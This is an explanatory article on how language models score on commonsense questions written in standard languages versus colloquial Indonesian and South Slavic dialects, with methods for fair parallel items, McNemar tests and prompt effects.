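# Colloquial versus standard language in tests of commonsense reasoning in language models

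## How the same question is tested in two forms of a language

Commonsense reasoning means drawing everyday conclusions from knowledge that people usually leave unstated, for instance that a glass will probably break if someone drops it. Most questions that test this in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are in the standard written form of a language, the one that schools teach. But many users write as they talk, or in their regional dialect. Several research groups have therefore asked models the same question in both forms to find out whether the wording changes the answer.

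### The COPA format

Much of this work goes back to the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), an English test that Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon published in 2011. Each COPA item has a premise, a question about its cause or effect, and two alternatives. *DIALECT-COPA* (Ljubešić, Galant and colleagues, 2024) gives an item with the premise "The movie tickets sold out", a question about its cause, and the alternatives "It was opening day for the movie" and "The movie received poor reviews".

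Opening day is the better answer, and most readers will choose it easily. They need to know that people like to see a new film early and that bad reviews tend to keep them away, but the item states neither fact. The answer is also not certain, since a film with terrible reviews can sell out. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, explain that in this format both alternatives are conceivable and the premise entails neither, yet human readers have no difficulty choosing. In effect items, the reader chooses a result of the premise instead of its cause. Gordon, in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the test's home page, gives the premise "I tipped the bottle", and the choice is between the liquid freezing and pouring out.

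COPA has 1,000 items, 500 for developing a system and 500 for the final test. Two people's answers agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.965, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and the 26 items on which they differed were replaced. Systems are usually scored by accuracy, the share of items they answer correctly. The correct alternative comes first or second at random, so guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%.

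In 2012 the best programs got 65.4% of the COPA test items right, against about 99% for people. These programs counted how often words from the premise appeared near words from each alternative in large text collections. Gordon and colleagues doubted that anyone could readily extract the knowledge COPA requires from such collections. Their doubt now looks mistaken, since Ljubešić and colleagues report that language models score above 99% on the English items.

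A score like that does not show how a model arrives at its answers. The items have been public for well over a decade, and Chifu, Glavaš and colleagues (2024) consider it very likely that the training data of current models include the English original. Their report, *VarDial Evaluation Campaign 2024*, describes a competition that used dialect versions of COPA. A model could do well by recalling the items, or by relying on associations between words like "tickets" and "opening". Changing the words while keeping the situation the same is one way to find out how much it relies on either.

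### Standard varieties, dialects and registers

Linguists use "variety" for any type of language, from English as a whole to the speeches of one politician. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a variety as a population of texts that share outside circumstances, namely who produced them, in what situation and when. A dialect depends on the speakers' region, class or ethnic group. A register depends on the situation, so one person will use different registers in a chat, a lecture and a textbook.

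The standard variety of a language is the one that has been codified. In *Standard English*, the sociolinguist Peter Trudgill explains codification as the process by which a variety gets a fixed and publicly recognised form, usually in dictionaries and grammar books. Languages differ in how far this has gone. *Variation is the Norm* (Lutgen, Plum and colleagues, 2026) reports that Luxembourgish has an official spelling, but schools do not teach it systematically and people spell in many different ways. Some dialects have no agreed spelling, so anyone who writes a test in them must decide how to spell each word.

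It is easy to run "non-standard" and "informal" together. Trudgill keeps them apart with a pair of sentences. "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip" is Standard English in a very informal style, because its grammar is standard. "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" is fairly formal, but the verb form "were" makes it non-standard. (Trudgill calls this scale of formality "style" and reserves "register" for the language of a particular subject. Grieve and colleagues' sense of register is wide enough for both.)

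A colloquial variety is the language of everyday conversation. It may differ from the standard in vocabulary, grammar and spelling, and it often differs on both of Trudgill's scales. *COPAL-ID* (Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest test of the same questions in both forms, with every item written in standard Indonesian and in the everyday Indonesian of Jakarta. When a model does worse on a colloquial version, the score alone doesn't show whether the informality or the regional forms caused the drop.

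### What makes a pair fair

One test item in two varieties, with the same meaning and the same correct answer, is a parallel pair. Researchers have four ways of producing the second version:

- Native speakers rewrite the item. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 people to do this in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that most African Americans speak.
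- A translator carries the item over from another language. For DIALECT-COPA, one native speaker of each dialect worked from the English original with the nearest standard translation alongside.
- A program applies grammatical rules. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, wrote rules for 189 features of English dialects, such as the one that turns "He speaks English" into "He speak English".
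- A language model does the rewriting. *AAVENUE* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to put COPA and other tests into African American Vernacular English.

Rules and models are cheap and can convert any number of items. Rules also let a researcher switch on one feature at a time and see its effect. Lin and colleagues object that rules can miss nuances of context, and that a model used as a translator may have the biases the researchers are looking for. Human writers avoid both problems, but they cost more and each has personal habits of speech.

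Whichever method produced it, a pair has to meet three conditions before its results mean much. The most basic is that both versions have the same meaning and the same answer. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) includes a computing question that a model converted into African American English and then back again. In the dialect version, the reader has to choose the statement that "hold weight", but in the version converted back, the reader has to choose the one that "is significant". A statement can be true without being significant, so a reader might reasonably choose a different answer. One of the options also came to describe procedures in "a foreign language", which is an unusual term for a programming language. To guard against such changes, most projects have a second person confirm that the rewritten item still poses the same problem.

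The wording also has to be natural, meaning that speakers of the variety would accept it as something they might say or write. Otherwise the model may be failing on language that nobody uses, so Lin and colleagues had their writers check and edit one another's versions. Stiff wording in the original also limits how natural a translation can be. The DIALECT-COPA translators found many COPA sentences somewhat artificial in the original, and more so in dialect.

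The last condition is that people score equally well on both forms. A rewrite can keep the meaning and sound right but still be harder, perhaps because a word with two senses has replaced a word with one. Human scores are the only direct check, and they have to come from people who know the variety. Wibowo and colleagues' annotators scored 95.00% on the standard items and 95.62% on the colloquial ones, so if a model does much worse on the colloquial items, the reason cannot be that they are harder for people. Many benchmarks have a meaning check but no human scores, which makes gaps between a model's scores on the two forms harder to interpret.

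### Counting the flips

Suppose a model answers n parallel pairs. Some items it gets right in the standard form and wrong in the variant. These are harmful flips, and b is their number. Others go from wrong to right. These are beneficial flips, and c is their number. Items that are right in both forms add equally to both scores and drop out when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves

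accuracy gap = (b − c) / n

A positive gap means that the model did better on the standard form. The same gap can come from very different patterns of flips, as two invented models show:

| 500 pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both forms | 400 | 120 |
| Harmful flips (b) | 40 | 140 |
| Beneficial flips (c) | 20 | 120 |
| Wrong in both forms | 40 | 120 |
| Accuracy, standard | 88% | 52% |
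| Accuracy, variant | 84% | 48% |
| Accuracy gap | 4 points | 4 points |
| (b − c)² / (b + c) | 6.67 | 1.54 |

The last row is McNemar's test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong results. The test assumes that the change of wording makes no difference on balance, so an item that flips is equally likely to flip either way, and b and c should be roughly equal. The larger the gap between b and c for a given number of flips, the larger the statistic. If it is above 3.84, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

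Model A flipped 60 items, and 40 of the flips were harmful. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in a hundred, so A's gap is significant. Model B flipped 260 items, split 140 to 120. A coin would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five, so B's gap is not significant. B may be guessing, since a model that picked every answer at random would flip about 250 of 500 items.

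Papers use slightly different versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring, which makes a significant result slightly less likely (6.02 for model A, 1.39 for B). When there are few flips, it is better to calculate the coin-toss odds exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, of which 8 flip one way and 1 flips the other. Nine tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, in 20 of 512 cases, or about 4%.

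Pairing the items makes the comparison much more precise because, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) notes, it controls for how difficult each item is. If model A had scored 88% on 500 standard items and 84% on 500 unrelated dialect items, an ordinary test of two percentages would give a p-value of about 0.07, and the same four-point difference would no longer be statistically significant.

Leaving out beneficial flips would be a mistake, because answers flip even when the question has not changed. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, ran identical questions twice through five small open models and found that 7.5% of the answers flipped because of tiny numerical differences in the computation. At that rate, 500 items would produce 37 or 38 flips. If these split evenly between harmful and beneficial, they cancel out of b − c, but counting only harmful flips would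 wrongly attribute about 19 of them to the wording.

A study needs many items to detect a small gap. By *PolyRoute*'s (2026) rule of thumb, the smallest difference a study will detect 80% of the time, at a stricter 1% significance threshold, is about 3.42 × √(d/n), where d is the share of items that flip and n is the number of pairs. With 500 pairs, that is 5.3 points for model A, which flips on 12% of items, and 11 points for model B, which flips on 52%. Benchmarks that break their results down by topic or region may have only a few dozen items in each group, which is enough to detect only very large gaps. Testing many models also produces false positives, since at the 5% threshold about one in twenty comparisons with no real difference will look significant by chance. Lin and colleagues correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, and *The Dialect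 Tax* (2026) applies the same procedure to their data.

These calculations can't detect unfair pairs. Suppose careless rewriting changed the correct answer in 20 of 500 items, but the answer key stayed the same. A model that answered every item correctly as worded would show 20 harmful flips, no beneficial ones, a gap of 4 percentage points and a McNemar statistic of 20. The result would be highly significant, but due entirely to the rewriting.

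### Prompts and perplexity

Studies differ in what they include in the prompt, the text a model receives, besides the test question. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions and the question. A few-shot prompt adds a few examples, usually with their answers. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, and an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" is often enough to produce them. These choices can change the gap between scores on the two forms of the language. Examples in a dialect show the model what the dialect looks like as well as what the task is, and Chifu and colleagues concluded from their competition that the information about the dialect helped most. Zero-shot and few-shot gaps are therefore not directly comparable.

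Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Colloquial and dialect sentences will often have a higher perplexity than their standard counterparts, simply because training collections contain less text like them.

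Suppose the pairs are fair, people do equally well on both forms, and a model still gets significantly fewer of the variants right. The tickets sold out for the same reason in both versions, so it is unclear whether the model chose opening day in the standard version by working out why tickets sell out or by responding to a familiar string of words.

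## Everyday Jakartan and standard Indonesian

People in Jakarta use standard Indonesian for writing and formal occasions, and a colloquial variety for most other things. Speakers of the colloquial variety call it "everyday language" and regard it as a register of Indonesian, according to *Indonesian ‘Family Problems’ Stories for SCOPIC* (Yanti and Shiohara, 2022). Elsewhere in the country, people regard it as the dialect of the capital, and it has some prestige. COPAL-ID contains 559 causal questions, each written in both standard Indonesian and the colloquial variety.

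Wibowo and colleagues wrote the questions from scratch. An Indonesian translation of COPA, XCOPA-ID, already existed, but most of its situations could happen anywhere or suited the United States better than Indonesia, and its phrasing was often awkward. They wanted questions that would be easy for someone used to life in Jakarta but not for an outsider.

### Writing the pairs

The five authors, who all grew up in Indonesia and know Jakarta well, wrote the items themselves, each aiming for at least 110 in standard Indonesian. Two of the other authors then answered each item without knowing the intended answer, and all five discussed any item that either of the two got wrong or doubted. For example, they rejected a question about where someone goes to pray on a Sunday because the answer choices were a church and a Buddhist temple, and both hold services that day.

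This is one of the effect questions they kept:

| | Standard Indonesian | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | Adik yang masih TK akan berangkat ke sekolah | younger-sibling who still kindergarten will leave to school | My little brother or sister, who is in kindergarten, is about to leave for school |
| Alternative 1 | Adik mencium tangan orang tua | younger-sibling kiss hand parent | He or she kisses our parents' hands |
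| Alternative 2 | Adik menunggu bis sekolah | younger-sibling wait-for bus school | He or she waits for the school bus |

The first alternative is correct because school buses are rare in Indonesia and children kiss the back of a parent's hand to show respect. An American reader would probably choose the bus. Everyone who took the test for the human scores got this item right, and at most one of the models did.

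Each writer then rewrote their own items in colloquial Indonesian, imagining a conversation in Jakarta in which someone might say them. In the guidelines' example, "Saya sedang dalam perjalanan ke sana" ("I am on my way there") could become "Gw otw" in a message to a friend. *Gw* is a short spelling of *gue*, "I", and *otw* is English "on the way". The guidelines also include a warning against "I sedang going ke there", a non-standard sentence that nobody would say. The writers got few other rules because the team wanted the variety of five people's own speech. A second writer checked that each rewrite was natural and kept the meaning, and the pair revised it until they agreed.

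A parallel pair can only partly capture real informal language. *IndoBERT-Relevancy* (2026), which describes a program for sorting Indonesian texts by topic, gives four example texts about a rise in fuel prices. The most formal announces the new price per litre, and the least formal jokes that filling the tank now feels like paying an instalment on a motorbike. These two texts share almost no words, but they also make different points. COPAL-ID's writers had to keep the point the same, so their colloquial sentences are probably less informal than what Jakartans post online.

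Even so, the two halves have little wording in common. Wibowo and colleagues measured this with BLEU, a score that researchers mostly use to compare a machine translation with a human one:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in one text that also appear in the matching sentence of the other, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. BP penalizes a text that is shorter than the other. Identical texts score 100, and the two halves of COPAL-ID score 3.98.

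That does not mean that 96% of the words are different. If a rewrite changes only the third word of a six-word sentence, five of the six words still match, but only three of the five two-word sequences, one of the four three-word sequences and none of the three four-word sequences. Jakartan Indonesian changes some of the language's most common words. Yanti and Shiohara list *gue* for *saya* ("I"), *nggak* for *tidak* ("not") and *udah* for *sudah* ("already"), as well as different verb endings and small particles such as *sih* and *deh*. A few such changes are enough to break up nearly every run of four words, even if the nouns stay the same. For comparison, *LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025), which tests Indonesian and 19 of the country's local languages, reports a BLEU of 8.03 between polite and casual Javanese, on a different set of sentences.

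### What people and models scored

The closed models in this table, ChatGPT and GPT-4, are the versions OpenAI offered in the last week of September 2023, and current models are several generations newer. BLOOMZ is an open multilingual model, and Sailor is an open model for Southeast Asian languages.

| | Standard (%) | Colloquial (%) | Gap (points) | Items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.00 | 95.62 | −0.62 | about −3 |
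| BLOOMZ | 66.91 | 58.68 | 8.23 | 46 |
| Sailor | 73.88 | 66.07 | 7.81 | 44 |
| ChatGPT | 76.74 | 76.57 | 0.17 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 92.13 | 91.06 | 1.07 | 6 |

Taken at face value, BLOOMZ's loss is statistically significant, however many flips it had. It got 185 standard items wrong, so it had at most 185 beneficial flips, and in that case 231 harmful ones. McNemar's statistic would then be 46²/416, or 5.09, which is above the 3.84 threshold. With fewer flips, the statistic would be larger. GPT-4's loss of six items would be significant only if all its flips were harmful. Even with seven harmful flips and one beneficial flip, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 7%.

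GPT-4 also refused to answer 15 of the standard items and 11 of the colloquial ones, and Wibowo and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. If those refusals come from the runs in the table, GPT-4's accuracy on the items it did answer was 94.7% for standard Indonesian and 92.9% for colloquial. Excluding refusals would then widen the gap from 1.1 points to 1.8, which is still small.

Because each item has only two possible answers, raw accuracy understates the open models' losses. A model that reliably answers a share k of the items and picks at random on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/2 on average. By that formula, k for BLOOMZ was about 34% in standard Indonesian and 17% in colloquial Indonesian, so the rewording halved it. Sailor's k fell from 48% to 32%, and GPT-4's only from 84% to 82%. The formula ignores partial knowledge, but it helps when comparing models that start from very different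 scores.

The human scores for each version come from two people. Each person answered 559 questions, so apparently nobody did both versions, and a difference of 0.62 points between two pairs of people means very little. Unlike most of the models, these people received worked examples and instructions to choose whatever was more likely in Indonesia and in Jakarta.

### How the prompt changes the gap

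Wibowo and colleagues tried eight prompt templates on the open models, each with no examples and with five, and reported a high score for each model. Scores depended heavily on the template. Sailor's score on the colloquial items ranged from 48.75% to 66.07%, a spread of 17 points, which is more than twice its gap between standard and colloquial. With a different template and no examples, BLOOMZ scored 59.57% instead of 58.68%, which would reduce its loss from 46 items to 41.

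Comparing the two halves under the same prompt is fairer. For BLOOMZ, the standard Indonesian scores in the first version of the paper allow this with six templates, each with and without examples. The twelve gaps range from −0.7 to 8.8 points and average 3.4, less than half the gap in the table.

The large gaps all come from four of the twelve prompts. These join the premise to each alternative with "because" or "therefore" (or the Indonesian equivalents), and the model's answer is the alternative to which it gives the higher probability as a continuation. Their gaps are between 6.4 and 8.8 points. The other eight prompts list both alternatives and ask for the more plausible one, and none of their gaps is above 3.6 points. This is partly because BLOOMZ usually did worse on the standard items when it was asked a question, so its score had less room to fall. But with no examples, one question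 prompt and one joined sentence gave almost the same score on the standard items (63.15% and 62.79%), and their gaps were 3.6 and 6.6 points. The joined sentences probably make a model depend more on how familiar the wording is, because the probability of the words alone decides the answer.

ChatGPT's gap changed just as much. Some of its prompts included an instruction to answer "from the perspective of someone accustomed to Jakartan culture in Indonesia":

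| Prompt for ChatGPT | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| No examples | about 5 |
| No examples, Jakartan instruction | 7.15 |
| Five examples (first version of the paper) | 3.04 |
| Five examples, Jakartan instruction | 0.17 |

The same model answered about 40 fewer items correctly in colloquial than in standard Indonesian under one prompt, but only one fewer under another. The instruction made things worse when given without examples. The examples for the colloquial test were in colloquial Indonesian, which may be why they helped. From the third row to the fourth, the model's colloquial score rose by 13 items while its standard score fell by three. The near-zero gap in the main results was measured with the most helpful of these four prompts, which included five solved examples. Jakartans do not normally add those when they type a question into a chatbot.

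The gap between GPT-4's scores on standard and colloquial items is small enough that it changed direction between versions of the paper. In the first version, GPT-4 scored 89.09% on the standard items and 89.62% on the colloquial ones, a difference of three items. Ljubešić and colleagues quote those figures in the paper on DIALECT-COPA. In the final version, GPT-4 did worse on the colloquial items, by six items. Neither result is evidence that the wording made any difference to GPT-4.

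Wibowo and colleagues also fine-tuned four smaller, older models, training them further on the task with Indonesian examples that GPT-4 had generated. These models' gaps were between −1.4 and 1.3 points, which they took as a sign that fine-tuning makes a model robust to colloquial text. The evidence from two of the models is weak, because they scored about 56% on the standard items, where guessing gives 50%, and so had little accuracy to lose. XLM-R Large, the best of the four, provides stronger evidence. It scored 64.22% on the standard items, close to BLOOMZ's score in the same version of the paper, but answered only seven fewer items correctly on the colloquial half, compared with 33 fewer for BLOOMZ.

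### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar wording

Most COPAL-ID items need some local knowledge, and a model can fail them without having any trouble with the language. Wibowo and colleagues sorted the items into three overlapping categories:

- *Terminology* (367 items) covers local names and terms. A man updates his KK, the document that lists the members of a household, because he has just married.
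- *Culture* (282 items) covers customs, such as the hand-kissing above, or the yellow flag that people put up outside a house where someone has died.
- *Language* (106 items) covers idioms and words with more than one sense.

All the models did best on the language items and worst on the culture items, which suggests that they understood standard Indonesian fairly well, including its idioms, but lacked facts about life in Jakarta. The comparison with XCOPA-ID also suggests this. In the first version of the paper, ChatGPT scored 90.80% on XCOPA-ID and 77.28% on the standard half of COPAL-ID, a drop of 13.5 points even though both are in standard Indonesian. Colloquial wording lowered its score by another 3.0 points. BLOOMZ dropped 10.7 points between the two datasets and another 5.9 with colloquial wording. GPT-4 dropped 8.1 points between the datasets but scored slightly higher on the colloquial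 wording. However, the two datasets contain different items, and the models may have seen the English originals of XCOPA-ID in training, which would make it look easier than it is.

Models still lacked some of this knowledge two years later. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) tested GPT-5 and two other models on Indonesian questions that usually require working out which province is meant before answering. Adding "Let's think step by step" improved GPT-5's accuracy on the Indonesian versions by only 2.63 points on average. Longer reasoning will not help much if the model has never learned the custom.

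Missing knowledge can't by itself produce a gap between the two versions, because a model that has never learned about the yellow flag will be guessing in both. It can hide a gap, though, because rewording a question that the model is only guessing at may change its answer but won't change its average score. An effect of wording should therefore show up most clearly on items where the model knows the facts.

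The category results roughly fit that. The open models' scores fell most on the language items, where they had scored highest in standard Indonesian. But the way these items work may also explain the drop. In one of them, thieves have broken into a neighbour's house. The correct alternative is "Dia cuma bisa gigit jari", literally "he can only bite his fingers", an idiom for being helpless. The wrong one is "Dia menggigit jarinya", "he bit his finger". The two differ partly in the verb prefix *meng-*, which only the literal sentence has, and colloquial Indonesian often shortens or drops such prefixes. A faithful rewrite could therefore make the two alternatives more alike. People evidently coped, but a model then faces a harder question about idioms as well as a less familiar style.

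It would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from this, because there are only 106 language items. If a model flips on 30% of them, the smallest gap that a test of this size can reliably detect is about 18 points, according to the rule of thumb from *PolyRoute*.

### Newer Indonesian tests

The results from 2023 and 2024 are still the main evidence on the colloquial half. Wibowo and colleagues have made both halves public, so anyone can test a new model on them, but newer models may have seen the items in training. Two papers from 2025 used COPAL-ID without reporting a separate colloquial score. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) report that Sailor2, a later open model in the Sailor series, scored 86.5% with three examples in the prompt, but they do not specify which half they used. Aji (who also worked on COPAL-ID) and Cohn removed the items that were too specific to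 Jakarta, translated the remaining 365 into the 19 local languages, and left out colloquial Indonesian.

IndoSafety compares formal and colloquial Indonesian, but it tests safety rather than common sense. It has 500 risky requests, such as asking for help with something illegal, each written in both forms. GPT-4o wrote the colloquial versions and native speakers corrected them. Eight of the ten models gave more unsafe answers to the colloquial requests, mostly by one to three percentage points, and Llama 3.1's rate was the same for both. The biggest increase was in SahabatAI, a model made for Indonesian, which went from 13.6% unsafe answers to 19.8%, or 31 more out of 500. Sailor2's rate fell from 40.2% to 32.8%. GPT-4o also judged which answers were unsafe, so some of these differences may come from how it interprets colloquial text.

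In Javanese, LoraxBench found the opposite of what COPAL-ID found in Indonesian. Javanese has a polite form, Krama, for speaking to parents, bosses and some strangers, and a casual form, Ngoko, for friends. Aji and Cohn translated their tests into both, and every model did better on Ngoko in every task, including the items from COPAL-ID. They explain this by noting that people write Ngoko far more often and that most of the Javanese Wikipedia is in it. Sundanese and Madurese also have polite and casual forms, but their speakers use the polite forms more than Javanese speakers do, including online, and the models did not do consistently better on either form in those languages. If Aji and Cohn's explanation is right, colloquial Indonesian is harder for some models mainly because they were trained on less of it, not because it is informal.

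## Three South Slavic dialects and their standard languages

Jakartans write a lot of everyday Indonesian online, and models can learn from it. The web contains very little text in the dialects of DIALECT-COPA, so this dataset is a harder test of whether a model can cope with a variety it has hardly seen. Ljubešić and colleagues added versions of all 1,000 COPA items in the speech of three small towns:

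- *Cerkno*, a dialect of Slovenian, as spoken in Idrija in the west of the country.
- *Chakavian*, a dialect of Croatian, as spoken in Žminj near the northern Adriatic.
- *Torlak*, a dialect of Serbian that shares features with Macedonian and Bulgarian, as spoken in Lebane in the southeast.

They looked for dialects that differ clearly from the standard and from one another, but chose each town based on where they could find a reliable translator. The Lebane dialect is closer to standard Serbian than most Torlak dialects are, which probably made that part of the test easier.

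### Writing down a spoken dialect

Dialectologists treat these dialects as purely spoken, and none of them has an agreed spelling. A Cerkno speaker might write the standard Slovenian word for water, *voda*, as *voda*, *uoda* or *woda*. The translators' main instruction was to write as they would to another speaker of the dialect, so each dataset reflects one person's spelling habits as well as the dialect. Those habits could affect the scores, since only *voda* matches the standard spelling.

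Perak, Beliga and Meštrović (2024), in *Incorporating Dialect Understanding Into LLM Using RAG and Prompt Engineering Techniques*, discuss this effect question:

| | English | Croatian | Chakavian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | The girl found a bug in her cereal | Djevojka je pronašla kukca u žitaricama | Mlada je našla neko blago va žitaricah |
| Alternative 1 | She poured milk in the bowl | Nalila je mlijeko u zdjelicu | Nalila je mlieko va škudelico |
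| Alternative 2 (correct) | She lost her appetite | Izgubila je apetit | Je zgubila tiek |

The Croatian and Chakavian premises share only one word, the helping verb *je*. Some of the other words change slightly (*mlijeko*, "milk", becomes *mlieko*), but others are replaced entirely. The last Chakavian sentence also begins with *je*, an example of the looser word order that Ljubešić and colleagues describe in dialect writing.

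The translators found many COPA sentences artificial, understandably, since they are short, isolated statements that are hard to imagine anyone saying in any dialect, such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass". Translating from the standard version as well as the English helps keep the standard and dialect versions close in meaning, but it may also have made the dialect wording more like the standard.

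The dataset's paper mentions no second speaker who checked the translations and reports no human scores. They would be especially useful because, as Ljubešić and colleagues point out, most speakers of the standard languages find some of these dialects hard to understand. A Slovenian from another region might also do worse on the Cerkno items. Nobody has reported how well dialect speakers do.

The 500 test items in each dialect are available only on request, to keep them out of the training data of new models. This helps only in part, because versions of the same items in English and the standard languages are public. Withholding only the dialect versions could even widen the gap between standard and dialect scores, if a model has memorised an item in the standard language but doesn't recognise it in dialect.

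### Scores and distance

Ljubešić and colleagues measured how far each dialect version is from the standard one using the Levenshtein ratio. It is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sentence into the other, rescaled so that identical sentences score 1 and completely different ones score 0. The edits can be to characters, which makes *mlijeko* and *mlieko* nearly identical, or to whole words, which makes them different. The researchers also counted how many of the 100 most frequent words in the standard version are among the 100 most frequent in the dialect version.

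| | Cerkno | Chakavian | Torlak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character similarity to the standard | 0.647 | 0.613 | 0.698 |
| Word similarity to the standard | 0.293 | 0.297 | 0.376 |
| Shared words among the 100 most frequent | 24 | 28 | 39 |

They then tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral on the 400 public training items, so that others could repeat the experiment. Each model answered both with no examples and with ten solved examples in the same variety. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the standard language, then for the dialect, with the gap in percentage points in brackets.

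| Model | Examples | Slovenian / Cerkno | Croatian / Chakavian | Serbian / Torlak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 96.0 / 59.5 (36.5) | 96.3 / 77.8 (18.5) | 96.8 / 92.5 (4.3) |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 98.0 / 73.8 (24.2) | 98.8 / 87.0 (11.8) | 99.0 / 96.8 (2.2) |
| Mixtral | 0 | 68.3 / 40.5 (27.8) | 70.5 / 58.0 (12.5) | 71.3 / 63.8 (7.5) |
| Mixtral | 10 | 80.3 / 50.0 (30.3) | 81.8 / 60.3 (21.5) | 79.5 / 74.8 (4.7) |

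GPT-4's drop in accuracy on Cerkno is far larger than any drop in the Indonesian results. Under the formula used for COPAL-ID, which assumes that a model answers some items reliably and guesses the rest, GPT-4 could reliably answer 92% of the items in standard Slovenian but only 19% in Cerkno.

Mixtral's 40.5% on Cerkno is too far below 50% to be due to chance. The model probably often failed to answer "1" or "2", which counts as an error. *JSI and WüNLP at the DIALECT-COPA Shared Task* (Ljubešić, Kuzman and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in two other models that scored below 50%. With ten examples, Mixtral scored 50.0%, the result expected from guessing. The examples may have taught it to answer in the right format, but these scores are no evidence that it understood Cerkno.

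The same report gives zero-shot scores for ten models, none of which reached 60% on Cerkno. The gap between standard Slovenian and Cerkno therefore depends mostly on how good a model is at standard Slovenian. GPT-4, the best model, has the largest gap. The older GPT-3.5 and the open multilingual model Aya-101 have smaller gaps, of 25.5 and 19.8 points, although both did worse than GPT-4 on Cerkno.

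According to Ljubešić and colleagues, accuracy roughly falls as a dialect's distance from its standard grows. Torlak fits this pattern, since it is the closest to its standard on all three measures and has the smallest gap in every row. The other two dialects fit less well. By characters, Chakavian is further from its standard than Cerkno is, but its gap is smaller in every row. Word similarity ranks the two in the right order, but they differ by only 0.004, which can hardly explain a difference of 18 points between GPT-4's gaps. The count of frequent words also gives the right order, but with only three dialects, a measure unrelated to accuracy would still rank them correctly one time in six.

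The amount of a variety in a model's training data may matter more than the variety's distance from the standard. GPT-4 lost only about one point on everyday Jakartan, which also shares little wording with its standard. Models may do better on Torlak because it is similar to Macedonian, which gives them a second standard language to draw on. The translators are another possible cause. Ljubešić and colleagues suggest that the Torlak translator's own speech is relatively close to standard Serbian, and because each dialect had only one translator, the translator's effect can't be separated from the dialect's.

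### What helped in the 2024 competition

Teams in the competition that Chifu and colleagues describe tried to raise these scores, using the 500 withheld test items. They had training items in Cerkno and Torlak but none in Chakavian, which the organisers kept as a surprise. These are the most informative results, in per cent:

| | Cerkno | Chakavian | Torlak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, Ljubljana team** | | | |
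| No examples | 59.4 | 75.4 | 90.8 |
| With dialect sentences | 69.6 | 84.6 | 94.6 |
| With ten unsolved items | 73.4 | 89.0 | 97.4 |
| **GPT-4, Rijeka team** | | | |
| No examples | 66.4 | 77.4 | 89.4 |
| With a dictionary | 68.8 | 76.0 | – |
| Step by step | 60.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Step by step, with a dictionary | 70.8 | 76.4 | – |
| **Aya-101, George Mason team** | | | |
| Four solved examples | 69.4 | 75.6 | 84.0 |
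| With extra training data (best of five runs) | 70.0 | 76.0 | 84.8 |

#### Dialect examples

The Ljubljana team's prompts included the first ten test items without their answers. One version presented them as items, with premise, question and alternatives, and another listed the sentences as samples of the language. The plain list accounted for most of the improvement, adding 10.2 of the 14.0 points on Cerkno, 9.2 of 13.6 on Chakavian and 3.8 of 6.6 on Torlak. This is the main evidence for Chifu and colleagues' conclusion that the examples helped mostly by showing the model the dialect.

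Mixtral's results, which come from the public training items, support that conclusion less well. A list of sentences raised its score on Torlak by 6.1 points, but a similar list in the standard languages raised its average score on those languages by 5.4, so some of the benefit must be unrelated to dialect. On Cerkno, the list brought Mixtral only to 51.5%, about chance level. Ljubešić, Kuzman and colleagues did not report the same comparison for GPT-4. It would have been hard to interpret, since GPT-4 scored about 96% on the standard items without a list and had little room to improve.

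Even so, adding ten unsolved items to the prompt took very little effort and raised GPT-4's score in all three dialects. A team from Würzburg instead fine-tuned Mixtral on 400 solved items in English or in the nearest standard language. The fine-tuned model scored 55.0% to 57.4% on Cerkno and 70.6% to 73.8% on Torlak. Mixtral did about equally well without fine-tuning when its prompt included ten unsolved dialect items or just their sentences.

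#### A dictionary in the prompt

The team from Rijeka gave GPT-4 dictionary entries from a collection of about 11,000 for Chakavian and 4,000 for Cerkno. They found no freely available dictionary of Torlak. With a simple prompt and the dictionary entries, GPT-4 got 12 more of the 500 items right on Cerkno and 7 fewer on Chakavian. The gain on Cerkno would be statistically significant only if fewer than 38 answers had changed between right and wrong, which is unlikely for a model that gets a third of the items wrong. With the same model and no examples, scores on Cerkno differed by 7 points between the Rijeka and Ljubljana teams' simple prompts, much more than the gain from the dictionary.

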